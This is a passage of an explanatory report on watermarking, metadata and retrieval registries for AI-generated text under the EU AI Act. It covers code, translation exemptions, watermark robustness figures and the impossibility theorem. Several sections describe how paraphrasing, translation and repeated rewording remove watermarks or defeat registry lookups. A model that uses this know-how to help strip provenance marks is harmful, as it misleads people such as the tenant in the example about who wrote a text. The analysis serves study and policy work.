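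Markup languages are the most awkward case. Suppose the letting agent asks the chatbot for a web page with a 300-word description of a flat. The answer is in HTML, a markup language that a browser interprets, so a literal reading of the exclusion would exempt the whole page. But the future tenant sees only the description, which is the kind of text the rule is about. The purpose on which the Commission relies therefore suggests marking the description but not the tags around it. The same applies if the software firm's chatbot receives its answers in JSON, a data format on the Commission's list, and then displays the sentences to the tenant. Relying on the file format to avoid marking would be a considerable legal risk.

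### Claude marks code anyway

Anthropic does not use the exclusion. Its watermark operates at the level of the model, and according to its help page, marking covers the coding tool Claude Code as well as the chat app. Anthropic says the watermark skips exact text in code, as it does in prose, but can affect arbitrary choices such as the wording of comments. It acknowledges that code generally contains less of the watermark than other text. In the refund function, the watermark could influence the comment and perhaps the names `held` and `owed`.

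Anthropic therefore decides what to mark token by token, rather than by kind of content as the Commission does. This avoids having to classify docstrings and web pages, because Anthropic marks freely chosen words wherever they appear.

Someone who suspects that Claude wrote a file could improve the odds of detecting the mark by testing only the longer comments, where it should be strongest. But programmers can delete comments without affecting the program, and compiling the code into a form the computer can run directly removes them anyway. A negative result is even weaker evidence about origin for code than for prose.

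Signed metadata does not currently fill the gap. Anthropic attaches it to supported file types such as PNG and JPEG. Its announcement also mentions SVG, a drawing format written in a markup language. An SVG file could be called either an image or source code, but treating it as an image makes sense because people look at the drawing, not the code. C2PA's method of storing a signed record in a comment block would work for ordinary code files, but any tool that removes comments would also remove the record.

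### Records outside the code

Software projects can also record the use of AI in their version history. Most teams keep their code in a version-control system, usually Git, which stores each set of changes as a "commit" with an author, a date and a message. A coding tool that makes the commit itself can add a line to the message naming the AI system. Git computes a hash of each commit from the files, the message and the previous commit's hash, so changing an old message changes the hash of every later commit, which other people with a copy of the project would notice.

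Unlike a watermark, the commit record survives formatting and renaming, which create new commits and leave the old ones in place. It also works as well for a five-line function as for a large program, because it does not depend on entropy.

Its weakness is that the people who make the commits control the messages. Programmers often combine several commits into one before sharing them and write a new message, which may omit the line about AI. Code that somebody copies from a chat window never had such a line. A commit may also mix human and machine work, in which case the note doesn't show which lines the AI wrote. And if another project copies the refund function, the commit history isn't copied with it.

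A signed build record links a finished program to the commit it was built from. The build system, which turns source code into installable software, signs a statement containing the program's hash, the commit and the build method. A customer can check that the hash matches and trace the program back to the commit. These records exist mainly for supply-chain security, since they make it harder to slip malicious code into a program unnoticed. They show which source code went into the program but not who or what wrote it, so they are only as informative about AI use as the notes in the commits.

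The Guidelines list logs and cryptographic proofs of provenance among the techniques that providers may use to mark content, but no provider has to use them for code, and the provider of a coding tool does not control its customers' projects. These techniques are better suited to a company's internal rules. If the property-software firm wants to know how much of its product AI wrote, it can require a note on AI use in every commit and reject changes that lack one. This would catch programmers who forget the note, but not a programmer who hides the use of AI. Such a programmer could also ask another model to rewrite the code, which makes the watermarks tested so far unreliable.

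## Translation, paraphrase and editing

Suppose the tenant waiting for her deposit reads only Polish. If the landlord writes her a letter in English without AI and the agent asks Claude to translate it, the Polish letter can carry Claude's watermark even though a person wrote the original. If instead the chatbot writes the English letter with a watermark and the agent runs it through a separate translation tool, almost none of the words that formed the watermark's pattern remain. The Polish letter then has no mark unless the tool adds its own, even though machines wrote both versions.

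Whether the landlord's letter should carry a mark depends on what legally counts as AI-generated. The chatbot's letter loses its mark through a statistical process, which lawmakers can do much less about.

### Human text that AI edits or translates

The Act's marking duty does not apply where an AI system only assists with standard editing, or does not substantially alter the user's input or its semantics. The European Commission describes standard editing as preparing existing content for publication or distribution, for example by improving grammar, readability or format, without generating anything new. An edit no longer counts as standard if it materially affects the meaning, style or intent of the text.

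The Commission's examples of exempt changes include spellchecking, minor stylistic polishing, transcripts of conversations and AI translations. Summaries need a mark, as do paraphrases that change "style, structure and meaning". An AI correction or translation of the landlord's whole letter is therefore exempt, but even an accurate one-paragraph summary of it needs a mark.

According to the law firm Covington, the Commission's draft Guidelines of May 2026 treated AI translations as substantive changes that require marking, along with summaries and the conversion of black-and-white images to colour. But the final Guidelines exempt translations and colour conversion.

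The exemption for translation is less secure than the one for spellchecking. A translation replaces nearly every word, so it is hardly a small edit. It fits the exception for unaltered semantics better, but the Act refers to both the input data and its semantics, and a court could decide that replacing the words substantially alters the input data. The Commission's list sets no conditions for translation, whereas polishing must leave the substance, meaning, style and messaging unchanged. But the general test still applies case by case, so a translation that also shortens a letter or makes it friendlier would probably need a mark.

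Two law firms' summaries differ from the Guidelines on which output providers must mark. According to William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026), providers must mark paraphrases that change meaning, style or structure, while the Commission's example joins the three with "and". The firm's version is safer to follow, because the Commission's definition of standard editing excludes changes to any one of meaning, style or intent. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* lists translation among several exemptions and adds that public and consumer-facing AI cannot use them. In the Guidelines, that restriction applies only to the exemption for technical output that stays inside a company, so the provider of a consumer translation app can rely on the translation exemption.

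A general-purpose chatbot both writes new text and edits existing text. The Commission accepts that its provider need not mark minor alterations, but to use this exemption the provider would have to separate requests such as "translate this" from requests such as "translate this and make it sound friendlier". Anthropic avoids the problem by marking everything its supported models write. The Guidelines permit this, since an exemption removes only the duty to mark. Anthropic warns on its help page that people use Claude to proofread, translate and summarise, so Claude may not be the author of a marked text. A detector can therefore link a person's own argument to Claude, which is most likely to affect people who write in one language and need to publish in another.

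A statistical watermark is weaker when the model has less choice between tokens. When Claude proofreads a 400-token letter, most of the next tokens are almost certain because it is mostly copying. Suppose 380 tokens have a probability of 99% and the other 20 are corrections with two equally good options. A single-layer SynthID-Text tournament then adds about four to the number of 1s the detector counts, and that number varies by chance with a standard deviation of 10. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector would flag the letter about 3% of the time.

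In a translation, the model chooses every word. If 150 of the 400 tokens offer two equally good options and the rest are 99% certain, the tournament adds 20 to the score, and the detector would flag the translation about 37% of the time. Real systems use more layers, so they detect more proofread and translated text. Without any special rule, human text thus stays largely unmarked after proofreading but not after translation.

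### How much editing a watermark can take

Changing one word in a text marked with SynthID-Text scrambles the scores of that word and the next four tokens, as renaming a variable does in code. A token's score is therefore useful only if that token and the four before it are unchanged.

Delbianco and colleagues express this as a formula. If someone replaces a share d of the tokens at random, and each score depends on h preceding tokens, the share of the signal that remains is:

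(1 − d)^(h + 1)

With h = 4 and d = 0.10, this gives 0.9⁵, or 0.59. Replacing one token in ten removes 41% of the signal.

The length a detector needs grows with the inverse square of the signal, so when editing leaves 59% of the scores intact, the text has to be 1/0.59², or about 2.9, times as long. The detector can't separate the intact scores from the damaged ones, which stay in the average and add noise but no signal. If it could ignore the damaged scores, 1.7 times the length would be enough.

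| Share of tokens replaced | Signal left | Length needed, compared with unedited text | Tokens needed at a bias of 0.095 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1 | 440 |
| 5% | 77% | 1.7 times | 730 |
| 10% | 59% | 2.9 times | 1,250 |
| 20% | 33% | 9.3 times | 4,100 |
| 30% | 17% | 35 times | 15,500 |

The last column assumes, as for short answers, a false-positive rate of 1% and a miss rate of 5%. By the same calculation, the more varied texts in Delbianco and colleagues' simulation can tolerate edits to about 8% of their tokens at a length of 1,000 tokens, 14% at 2,000 and 20% at 4,000. A provider that assumed its detector could ignore the damaged scores would wrongly claim a tolerance of 36% at 4,000 tokens. More predictable texts, with a bias of 0.047, need to be roughly four times as long for the same tolerance.

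The formula assumes that the editor replaces tokens independently of each other, does not know the key and leaves the number of tokens unchanged. People's edits are usually more clustered, which damages the signal less. Suppose the agent cuts two separate sentences of 20 tokens from the 400-token answer and rewrites a third. Each cut spoils the scores of the next four tokens, and the rewritten sentence spoils its own 20 and the next four. Of the 360 remaining tokens, 328 have intact scores, so 91% of the signal is left. For 20 replaced words scattered across the same 360 tokens, the formula gives only 75%.

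This supports Anthropic's assurance that its watermark survives light editing, and Nemecek and colleagues conclude the same about SynthID-Text from published research. They add that nobody outside the company knows how much editing the deployed version can withstand.

A shorter window would make the watermark more robust. With h = 1, as in the green-list method described earlier, replacing 10% of the text leaves 81% of the signal. Unigram, a variant with one fixed green list for every position, has h = 0 and keeps 90%. But *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder, 2026) points out that a fixed list is vulnerable to reverse engineering. Anyone who works out which words a provider favours can avoid them or imitate the mark. Providers accept some fragility because longer windows repeat less often, which makes the favoured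 words harder to work out.

Editing can also cause a detector to rule out a watermark that is present. Delbianco and colleagues set their detector's thresholds on unedited text, so that it would wrongly rule out the watermark in about 10% of marked texts. When they replaced 15% of the tokens, it ruled out the watermark in 80% to 99.8% of the texts. With thresholds set on text edited to the same degree, the error rate stayed near 10%, but the detector returned more inconclusive results. A provider that sets thresholds only on unedited text will therefore wrongly tell many users that edited text has no mark.

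### Paraphrase and translation in tests

A paraphrase replaces, moves, adds and deletes words all at once, and a translation changes nearly all of them. Delbianco and colleagues explicitly exclude both from their formula, so only experiments can show how much of a mark remains afterwards.

*Can Watermarks Survive Translation?* (He, Zhou et al., 2024) reports the first systematic test of translation. The researchers generated 200-token English texts from 500 prompts with two open models, Baichuan-7B and Llama-2-7B, and used GPT-3.5 to translate them into Chinese, Japanese, French and German. They compared the detector's score for each text before and after translation. The relative error is the average change as a share of the original score, so a score that falls to zero has a relative error of 100%.

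They tested the green list, an "unbiased" watermark that leaves the model's average probabilities unchanged, and SIR, which favours similar words after passages with a similar meaning. In a separate test on summaries and answers, the model wrote in Chinese and GPT-3.5 translated the text into English. The last column gives the AUROC for that test.

| Watermark | Relative error, Baichuan-7B | Relative error, Llama-2-7B | AUROC after translation from Chinese |
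|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 93% | 90% | 0.61 |
| Unbiased watermark | 98% | 97% | 0.54 |
| SIR | 90% | 84% | 0.67 |

The marks did no better in French and German than in Chinese and Japanese, even though French and German are much closer to English. This makes sense, because a detector treats "return" and its French translation as unrelated tokens, however similar the sentences are. The models and the translator are now old, but SynthID-Text also computes its seed from the exact preceding tokens, so it has the same problem.

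More recent tests have concentrated on paraphrase. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026) summarises WaterPark, a 2025 benchmark by Liang and colleagues that compared ten watermarks under twelve kinds of attack. The detection rate for SynthID-Text fell from 99.8% on untouched text to 49.8% after moderate paraphrasing. After a single rewrite by ChatGPT, detection rates were below 30% for every method. Results also varied greatly with the model that wrote the text. Under the same attack, the detector found the green-list watermark in 85.8% of texts from one model and 33.4% from another. Robustness measured on one model is therefore a poor guide to robustness on a provider's next model.

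Tamim and Khan's own results look even worse. They had a small language model paraphrase marked texts and kept only versions that scored as close in meaning to the original. Where the detector had found the mark in the original, paraphrasing removed it in all 100 cases for the green list, all 41 for Unigram and 58 of 59 for SynthID-Text.

These percentages rest on very few texts. The researchers generated 30 texts per method, and before any paraphrasing the detectors found the mark in only nine, five and six of them. The 200 cases are therefore repeated paraphrases of 20 originals. The detectors performed poorly even on unaltered text, missing the mark in 70% to 83% of it, and the SynthID-Text detector also flagged 5.4% of paraphrased human texts. The similarity score is a weak check too. Delbianco and colleagues warn that such scores can miss a negation or a changed name, so "the landlord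 need not return the deposit" might pass as a paraphrase of "the landlord must return the deposit".

WaterPark is better evidence because its detectors worked almost perfectly on unaltered text. The little public information about deployed systems also suggests that changing the text makes detection less reliable. The headline of Rijo's report on OpenAI's textGrain gives a detection rate of 17% after 25% of the words are changed. Anthropic lists heavy editing, paraphrase and translation among the reasons its detector may find nothing.

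### Watermarks tied to meaning

Most text watermarks are fragile because they depend on a hash of the exact wording. Some researchers replace the hash with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a word or passage. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so a small change in wording changes the watermark only a little.

Zhiwei He and colleagues identified two conditions for a mark to survive translation. Words that translate each other must be on the same list, green or red, and passages that translate each other must produce the same lists. SIR already aims at the second condition. To meet the first, they used a dictionary of five languages to group words that translate each other and gave each group a single value. On translated text, the resulting watermark, X-SIR, raised the AUROC by 0.22 on average and increased the share of marked texts detected by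 45 percentage points.

X-SIR worked much better for Chinese and Japanese than for French and German, which the Baichuan model's vocabulary covered less well. The dictionary also contains only whole words, while models often write in fragments of words. He and colleagues acknowledge that X-SIR does not solve the problem.

DEW, a method by Schäfer and colleagues, does not use a dictionary. At each step, the software computes one embedding for the preceding text and one for each likely next token. It multiplies both by secret tables of random numbers, so that outsiders cannot predict the result, and measures how closely the two results point in the same direction. It raises the token's score more for closer matches and lowers it for poor ones. To detect the mark, the software repeats the calculation and checks whether the matches are closer than chance would produce.

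In the paper's tests, DEW had the highest detection rates after translation of all the watermarks compared, and competitive rates after paraphrase. It also added less computation than other methods based on meaning. One of these, k-SemStamp, took about twelve times as long as DEW because it generates whole sentences until one fits the watermark. DEW's text quality was competitive only at a lower watermark strength, so a provider would have to choose between better text and a more robust mark.

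SynthID-Text can hide its signal in the choice between "return", "repay" and "refund", because the reader does not care which one it picks. A watermark that resists synonym replacement has to treat all three nearly alike, so its signal has to come mostly from choices between words that differ in meaning, and those choices could affect what the text tells the reader. He et al. found no loss of quality when they compared X-SIR with SIR, but they measured how many words the outputs shared with reference texts, which reveals little about factual errors. Factual errors would be the most serious problem in the letter about the deposit.

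DEW and X-SIR are research prototypes, so providers do not have to adopt them yet under the Commission's reading of the state of the art.

### The impossibility theorem

Better watermarks may resist more kinds of editing, but there is a theoretical limit. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) defines a strong watermark as one that nobody with realistic computing power can erase without making the text significantly worse, while a weak watermark only has to withstand a defined set of changes, such as copying or a limited number of edits. The paper proves that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions.

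The first assumption is that the person who wants to remove the mark can judge quality, meaning how well a text answers the original request. The new text does not have to keep the meaning of the marked one. A student with a marked essay, for example, only needs a different essay that would earn the same grade.

The other assumption is that at least some small random changes leave the quality intact, and that a long enough series of such changes can lead from any good answer to any other.

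The proof uses the same principle as shuffling a pack of cards. After enough shuffles, the order of the cards no longer depends on the starting order. Similarly, if someone keeps making small random changes to a text and rejects those that lower its quality, the result eventually no longer depends on the original. Because the secret key influenced only the original, the final text does not depend on the key either.

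A useful detector has a low false-positive rate, so it will almost certainly classify the final text as unmarked. The argument holds even if the key, the detector and the watermarking method are secret and the person has only a weaker model than the one that wrote the text.

In its basic form, the theorem guarantees success with a probability of about (1 − p)/2, where p is the false-positive rate. At a false-positive rate of 10%, that is 45%. The probability is halved because this version assumes only that answers of median quality or better are connected, and a marked answer may fall below the median. If weaker answers are also connected, the probability approaches 1 − p.

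Zhang and colleagues also tried the idea on three watermarks, using 200-token news texts from Llama-2-7B. The average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for the green list, from 8.2 to 1.5 for Unigram and from 3.5 to 0.7 for a method that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. All three averages ended below 1.645, the usual threshold for a false-positive rate of 5%. GPT-4 compared the texts before and after on a scale from −1 to 1 and rated the changed versions worse by less than 0.1.

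The assumption about judging quality has become easier to satisfy since 2023, as the researchers expected, because better models are also better judges. The assumption about small changes is more doubtful. Good answers might fall into separate groups, such as letters and tables, with only bad answers in between. A series of small changes would then stay in the group where it started, and some of the mark might remain.

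Zhang and colleagues reply that a text can be watermarked only if it has many good versions. Where only one answer is right, as in a calculation, any change spoils the text, so nobody can watermark it. This shows that any watermarked text has many good versions, but not that small steps connect them all. The theorem also does not specify the number of steps, which could be large for a long and complicated text.

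The theorem also does not guarantee that the text keeps its content. Someone who needs a particular contract or an article with a particular argument may find that the final version is just as good but no longer what they wanted. Weak watermarks remain possible, and researchers have proved that some withstand a limited number of edits. Zhang and colleagues think weak watermarks could help trace exact copies, keep AI text out of training data, and make misuse harder.

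This means that no provider subject to Article 50(2) can promise a mark that resists every determined attempt to remove it. Delbianco and colleagues see no contradiction between the theorem and the law, since the Act requires robustness only as far as technically feasible. But a provider could not use the theorem to excuse a watermark that disappears when someone rewords a few sentences, because the theorem is about people who keep changing a text until the mark is gone.

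### Translation cycles and exempt translators

The Code requires signatories to test their text watermarks against ordinary processing and deliberate attacks. Ordinary processing includes replacing words, adding and deleting characters, paraphrasing, and translating a text into another language and back. These tests are demanding for a watermark such as SynthID-Text, given its results in WaterPark. But the Code sets no figure for error rates, so a signatory can document poor results and still meet its commitment to test.

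The Commission's exemption for translations does not conflict with these tests, because it concerns what a translation tool must add to its output, while the tests concern what the original's watermark can withstand. Together, however, they allow text written entirely by machines to go unmarked. If the agent runs the chatbot's letter through a separate translation tool, the tenant receives a letter with no mark in it. Neither provider has broken the law, because the chatbot's provider marked the English version and the translation tool's provider has no duty to mark the Polish one. If the agent had used Claude for the translation, the letter could have carried a mark, but the mark would have been the same if the landlord had written the English version herself.

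The Commission could limit the exemption to translations of human writing. A translation tool would then have to establish whether a person wrote the original, and the only practical way would be to check it for marks before translating it. The Code requires signatories to make watermark detection work across providers by 2 February 2027, which might make such a check possible. The check would work best on long, unedited documents. A 400-token letter would often be too short, especially if it had been reworded.

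## Registries: checking content against a provider's records

A registry doesn't change the wording of a text, so it doesn't rely on a pattern that editing could destroy. The provider keeps a record of the chatbot's answer about the deposit, and software later compares the tenant's email with that record. Whether the comparison works depends on what the provider stored.

### What a provider can store

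Keeping the full text of every answer, which the Code calls logging, gives the most complete record. If the software finds a match, a person can read the two texts side by side.

An exact hash takes far less space, since the common SHA-256 function turns any text into a 32-byte code. But the agent changed the greeting, so the email's code no longer matches the stored one and the lookup finds nothing. Changing a single comma would have the same effect. Software can delete punctuation and spaces before computing the hash, so that changes to them don't prevent a match, but a changed word still does.

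A fingerprint is a description that changes only a little when the content changes a little. For text, the software can hash every overlapping run of, say, eight words. A 300-word answer has 293 such runs. Replacing one word in the middle changes eight of them and leaves 285 intact. If somebody replaces a share d of the words at random, the share of intact runs is (1 − d)⁸. Replacing 25% of the words leaves about 10% of the runs intact, or 29.

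A watermark detector would work poorly on so little text, because it looks for a slight excess over chance. For a registry, 29 shared runs are strong evidence, since people writing independently rarely use the same eight words in a row, except in stock phrases and quotations, such as a sentence from the tenancy law.

### One lookup, from email to verdict

The other common fingerprint for text is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a passage's meaning. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) proposed a registry of this kind in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*.

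When the chatbot writes an answer, the software computes its embedding yᵢ and stores it. When the tenant submits the email, the software computes an embedding q in the same way and compares it with every stored one:

score = maxᵢ (q · yᵢ) / (|q| |yᵢ|)

The fraction measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, and the score is its highest value. If the score exceeds a threshold T, the registry reports a match.

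Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses three. Suppose the stored deposit answer is (0.80, 0.60, 0.00), a stored answer about Newton is (0.00, 0.60, 0.80), and the email is (0.75, 0.65, 0.10). The email scores 0.99 against the deposit answer and 0.47 against the Newton answer. If T is 0.9, the first score is above it, so the verdict is that the provider's system wrote the text or something very close to it.

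Changing one word has little effect on the embedding. One encoder (the software that computes the embedding) that Krishna and colleagues used averages the numbers for all the tokens, so replacing one token in 400 moves the average by only 1/400 of the difference between the old token's numbers and the new one's.

Lowering T finds more rewritten text but also flags more human-written text. A lawyer who explains the same deposit rules in her own words will score well above 0.47, because she is writing about the same subject.

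### The 2023 experiments on paraphrase

To test the idea, Krishna and colleagues built a paraphrasing model called DIPPER and had it rewrite AI answers of about 300 tokens. At its strongest setting, it changed roughly 60% of the words and reordered the text. They compared a green-list watermark with registries searched in two ways, by embedding and by BM25, an older search method that ranks texts by the words they share and gives rare words more weight. They set every detector to flag 1% of human answers wrongly. These are the results for GPT2-XL, a small model from 2019:

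| Detector | Unedited answers recognised | Recognised after the strongest paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Green-list watermark | 100% | 55.8% |
| Registry of 3,000 answers, embedding search | 100% | 87.7% |
| Registry of 3,000 answers, word search | 100% | 97.8% |
| Registry of 9,000 answers from three models, embedding search | 100% | 75.4% |
| Registry of 9,000 answers from three models, word search | 100% | 95.2% |

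Surprisingly, searching for shared words worked better on paraphrased text than searching for meaning. This is probably because even a thorough paraphrase keeps names, numbers and technical terms, and BM25, the word-search method, gives the most weight to rare words like these.

Nine thousand answers make a very small registry, so the researchers repeated the test with registries of up to 15 million texts, using word search. For texts in the style of books, the share of paraphrases recognised fell from 98.3% with a million records to 97.3% with 15 million. For texts in the style of Wikipedia, it fell from 90.0% to 80.4%. A large registry is more likely to contain something that resembles a given human text, so the threshold has to rise to keep false positives at 1%. If every further fifteenfold increase lowered the Wikipedia-style share by another 9.6 percentage points, it would be about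 63% with two billion texts, though this is a crude extrapolation from two measurements.

The models are old, but this matters less here than in tests of watermarks or of detectors that judge style, because a registry only searches for a stored text, regardless of how well the model writes. The false-positive rate is a bigger concern. Krishna and colleagues themselves consider 1% probably too high for practical use.

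### Later work and ways around a registry

Krishna and colleagues thought that only a provider could test a registry with a billion entries, because generating that many answers would cost outsiders about $1 million. Later research has mostly reused the registry idea for other purposes. *SEFD* (2024) combines a conventional detector with a pool of known AI texts and adds to the pool as it finds more. It notes that a weak encoder can match a human answer to a stored AI answer on the same subject. *FAID* (2025) stores embeddings of labelled examples and of texts it meets in use, and classifies a new text by its nearest neighbours. This helps with unfamiliar models, but the result is a guess based on resemblance rather than a record of what a provider's system wrote. *ARB* (2026), a benchmark for AI-text detectors, still cites Krishna and colleagues' 2023 paper for retrieval as a defence.

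Repeated paraphrasing is harder to withstand than a single pass. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, reports that five rounds reduced the accuracy of retrieval by 75%. It does not establish whether the rewriting had destroyed the original meaning or the search had failed to recognise it. A better encoder would help if the search was at fault, but if the meaning was lost, the result is arguably a different text and the failure hardly matters.

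Someone with access to the registry could also keep rewording a text until the answer changes to "no match". Krishna and colleagues point out that users can't run their own copy of the registry, so the provider can limit the number of queries or admit only verified users. Users could also request a long text in small pieces, each too short to match reliably. Krishna and colleagues suggest storing each piece with its prompt, which contains the pieces before it. The Code by Bontcheva and colleagues rules this out by restricting logs to output data.

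The opposite attack makes human writing look AI-generated. Anyone can paste a journalist's article into a chatbot and ask it to repeat the text word for word. The provider's records then list the article as its system's output. Dates are the best defence, since an article published in March cannot have come from an answer recorded in June. But this works only if somebody can prove when the human version appeared, which is easy for a newspaper article but difficult for a private letter.

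### Code, short answers and translations

The provider can record the five-line refund function as easily as a poem, because storing text requires no choice between words. This gives registries an advantage over watermarks for copied code. Before comparing code, software can also remove comments, apply a standard format and replace every variable name with a placeholder, so that renaming `owed` to `deductions` makes no difference.

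But after this treatment, the refund function is the same as any other function that adds two pairs of numbers, subtracts one sum from the other and never returns less than zero. Many programmers must have written one. A match shows that the provider's system once produced this code, but this copy may have come from somewhere else.

Entropy therefore still matters, only at a later stage. Suppose an answer has W equally likely wordings and the provider's system has given it N times. If a person independently chooses among the same wordings, the chance of an exact match with at least one record is:

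1 − (1 − 1/W)ᴺ

| Text | Wordings W | Times answered N | Chance that a person's text matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" as the capital of France | 1 | any number | 100% |
| Answer with 10 bits of entropy | 1,024 | 1,000 | 62% |
| Answer with 40 bits of entropy | about 1.1 trillion | 1,000,000 | about 1 in a million |

Exact matches are rarer than this because people phrase things somewhat differently from a model. A similarity search produces more matches because it accepts near misses. The last row corresponds to a 400-token answer with only 0.1 bits per token. Such a text is very hard to watermark, but an exact search of the registry could tie it to the provider's system with confidence.

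Registries also work on shorter text than watermarks do. In the tests by Krishna and colleagues, word search recognised fewer than a quarter of paraphrased texts when the query had 20 tokens, but its performance began to level off at around 50. The letting agent's 40 invented reviews have about 50 tokens each, so a ratings website could check them one by one, even though each is far below the Code's 200-token limit for watermarks.

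Translated text is harder to match. The Polish version of the chatbot's letter shares little with the English record except names, dates and amounts, so a search for words or hashes fails. An encoder trained on many languages can give a sentence and its translation similar embeddings, so the registry might still find the English original, whereas an ordinary watermark has almost no chance of surviving translation. Detectors that judge style also become less accurate. *ARB* cites an experiment in which translating, summarising or paraphrasing ChatGPT's answers lowered the accuracy of trained classifiers by 12 to 13 points.

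The same tolerance creates a new kind of error, in which a search matches text that a person wrote. When the landlord writes his own letter and Claude translates it into Polish, a registry would record the Polish text, and a multilingual search could then match the landlord's English original to that record. The problem is worse with proofreading. If Claude corrects 20 tokens in a 400-token letter, the landlord's uncorrected draft is nearly identical to the stored output, and any similarity search will report it as a match. Watermarking avoids this error because the landlord wrote the draft before the software chose any words.

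Krishna and colleagues discuss a related problem with famous texts that models have memorised, such as the Gettysburg Address, and suggest searching the training data as well. But the landlord's letter is not in the training data, so the provider would have to store what he typed, which the Code again rules out. The provider could instead leave translations and corrections out of the registry, if it can recognise such requests.

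### Storage and search for one provider

Krishna and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a registry for ChatGPT would need 5 terabytes (TB) of storage a month, assuming two billion visits a month and 500 tokens per visit. The calculation below assumes that a provider generates a billion answers a day, each 300 words (1,800 bytes) long, and keeps the records for a year, for a total of 365 billion answers.

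| Record | Size per answer | Total after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Exact hash | 32 bytes | 12 TB |
| Full text | 1,800 bytes | 657 TB |
| Hashes of all eight-word runs, 8 bytes each | 2,344 bytes | 856 TB |
| Embedding of 768 numbers, 4 bytes each | 3,072 bytes | 1,121 TB |

Both kinds of fingerprint take up more space than the text itself, because a page of text is already tiny. A fingerprint saves a great deal of storage for a video. This fits the Code's suggestion that logging may suit text, while fingerprints may suit audio and images. A provider can shrink the fingerprints by keeping only some of the runs or rounding the numbers, but this loses some accuracy.

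At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing a year of text would cost about $13,000 a month, which is trivial for a company of this size.

Searching is harder when the registry must find similar texts, not just exact matches. Software can keep exact hashes in sorted order and find any entry among 365 billion in about 39 steps. A similarity search that compares the query with every record has no such shortcut. Krishna and colleagues needed one second to search 15 million texts on a computer with 14 processor cores. At that speed, one search of the whole registry would take 6.8 hours, or 24 seconds on a thousand such computers. A million checks a day would require about 280,000 of them running around the clock.

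A provider would instead use an index, as search engines do, to compare the query with only the small part of the collection most likely to match. An index that reduced the work by a factor of 1,000 would bring the number of computers needed down to 280, though it would sometimes miss the right record. Limiting the search to a range of dates also reduces the work. Krishna and colleagues suggest that a teacher could search only the weeks in which students were working on an assignment. If the tenant knows that the agent wrote the email within a particular week, the search covers 7 billion answers instead of 365 billion.

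So the cost of the computers does not rule out registries, at least for large providers.

### What the records reveal

Chatbot answers repeat what people type. The answer about the deposit may include the tenant's name, her address and the damage she allegedly caused. A registry of full texts would keep much of the content of private conversations for as long as somebody might want to check a text.

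Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), companies must not keep personal data longer than they need it, and people can ask them to delete it. Krishna and colleagues argued that detecting AI text could justify temporarily refusing to delete it, for example because a law requires detection. The final Code weakens that argument because it treats registries as optional, so a provider can hardly claim that the law obliges it to keep one. Krishna and colleagues also noted that OpenAI stored conversations for 30 days to monitor abuse, even if users had opted out of longer storage. Such a log could serve as a registry at little extra cost, but the record would be deleted before a dispute over a deposit reached court.

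Some business customers, such as hospitals and banks, have contracts that require the AI company to delete all inputs and outputs immediately after processing. If the property-software firm has such a contract, the model developer cannot keep a registry of the chatbot's answers, so the firm would have to build its own. The contract might allow the developer to keep hashes of the answers instead, but a customer who pays for zero retention is unlikely to want them kept permanently.

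Hashes do not completely solve the privacy problem. Suppose someone has a copy of an AI-written letter with the refund amount blacked out. If the amount is a whole number of euros up to 2,000, they can submit all 2,000 possible versions. An exact-hash registry will match only the correct one, revealing the amount. A similarity search that answers only yes or no would match every version, so it would not reveal the amount, but it would confirm that the chatbot wrote such a letter. Krishna and colleagues therefore recommend giving only yes-or-no answers, limiting queries and restricting access to trusted users such as teachers.

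To find out where the email came from, the tenant also has to disclose it to an AI company, perhaps to several in turn, because providers have no shared registry. The Code requires signatories to delete the submitted content immediately after the check. It also encourages them to ask only for a derivative that does not reveal what the content means, such as an exact hash. Embedding search withstands rewording best, but it is the hardest method to reconcile with this privacy advice because an embedding represents the text's meaning.

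### How registries became optional

The drafters at first gave registries a larger role. Under the European Commission's *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in December 2025, signatories "will establish and maintain" fingerprinting or logging where necessary to make up for deficiencies in metadata and watermarks. The draft suggested direct logging for text. Metadata and watermarks can do little for short chat answers, so many providers would probably have had to keep logs.

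In March 2026, the European Commission's *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) made fingerprinting and logging optional by changing "will" to "may", and cited privacy, security, scale and cost as reasons for caution. The chairs explained that they had made measures voluntary where these went beyond the Act. The final version keeps fingerprinting and logging optional and adds that neither is sufficient alone. The wording of Article 50(2) supports this choice, because it requires marking and a registry does not mark anything. But the Act's recital on marking techniques lists logging and fingerprints as examples.

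Signatories who choose to keep a registry must let users see the logging policy and control what the provider records, who can access it and how long it is kept. They must also delete the logs as soon as they have served their purpose. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) notes that the Code does not explain in detail how to run such a system while protecting privacy. It is also unclear when a log kept for detection has served its purpose, since someone may want to check a text years later. Because users control the logging, someone who wants to post invented reviews can switch it off.

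The first draft also contained a kind of registry that users would keep themselves. For text that cannot carry metadata, signatories would have had to offer a certificate, a signed copy of the output that a user could show as proof that AI wrote it. The second draft only encouraged such certificates, and the final Code does not mention them. Certificates would have avoided most of the privacy problem, because the provider would not have needed to store anything. But they would have helped only people who want to disclose their use of AI, such as a letting agent who attaches the certificate to the email.

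## Open-weight models: marks that the user controls

A registry works only if every answer passes through the provider's servers. An open-weight model is one whose parameters (weights) anyone can copy, run and change. If the property-software firm downloads such a model and runs its chatbot on its own computers, the model's developer never receives the answer about the deposit, so it cannot record it.

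Signed metadata has a similar problem. The program that saves a file writes the record and signs it with a private key. If a developer shipped that key with software for laptops, any user could extract it and sign files in the developer's name, so a signature made on a laptop is weak evidence of who signed. The Code by Bontcheva and colleagues requires signatories to keep their signing keys confidential, except where the setting does not permit it, such as when the system runs on the user's own machine.

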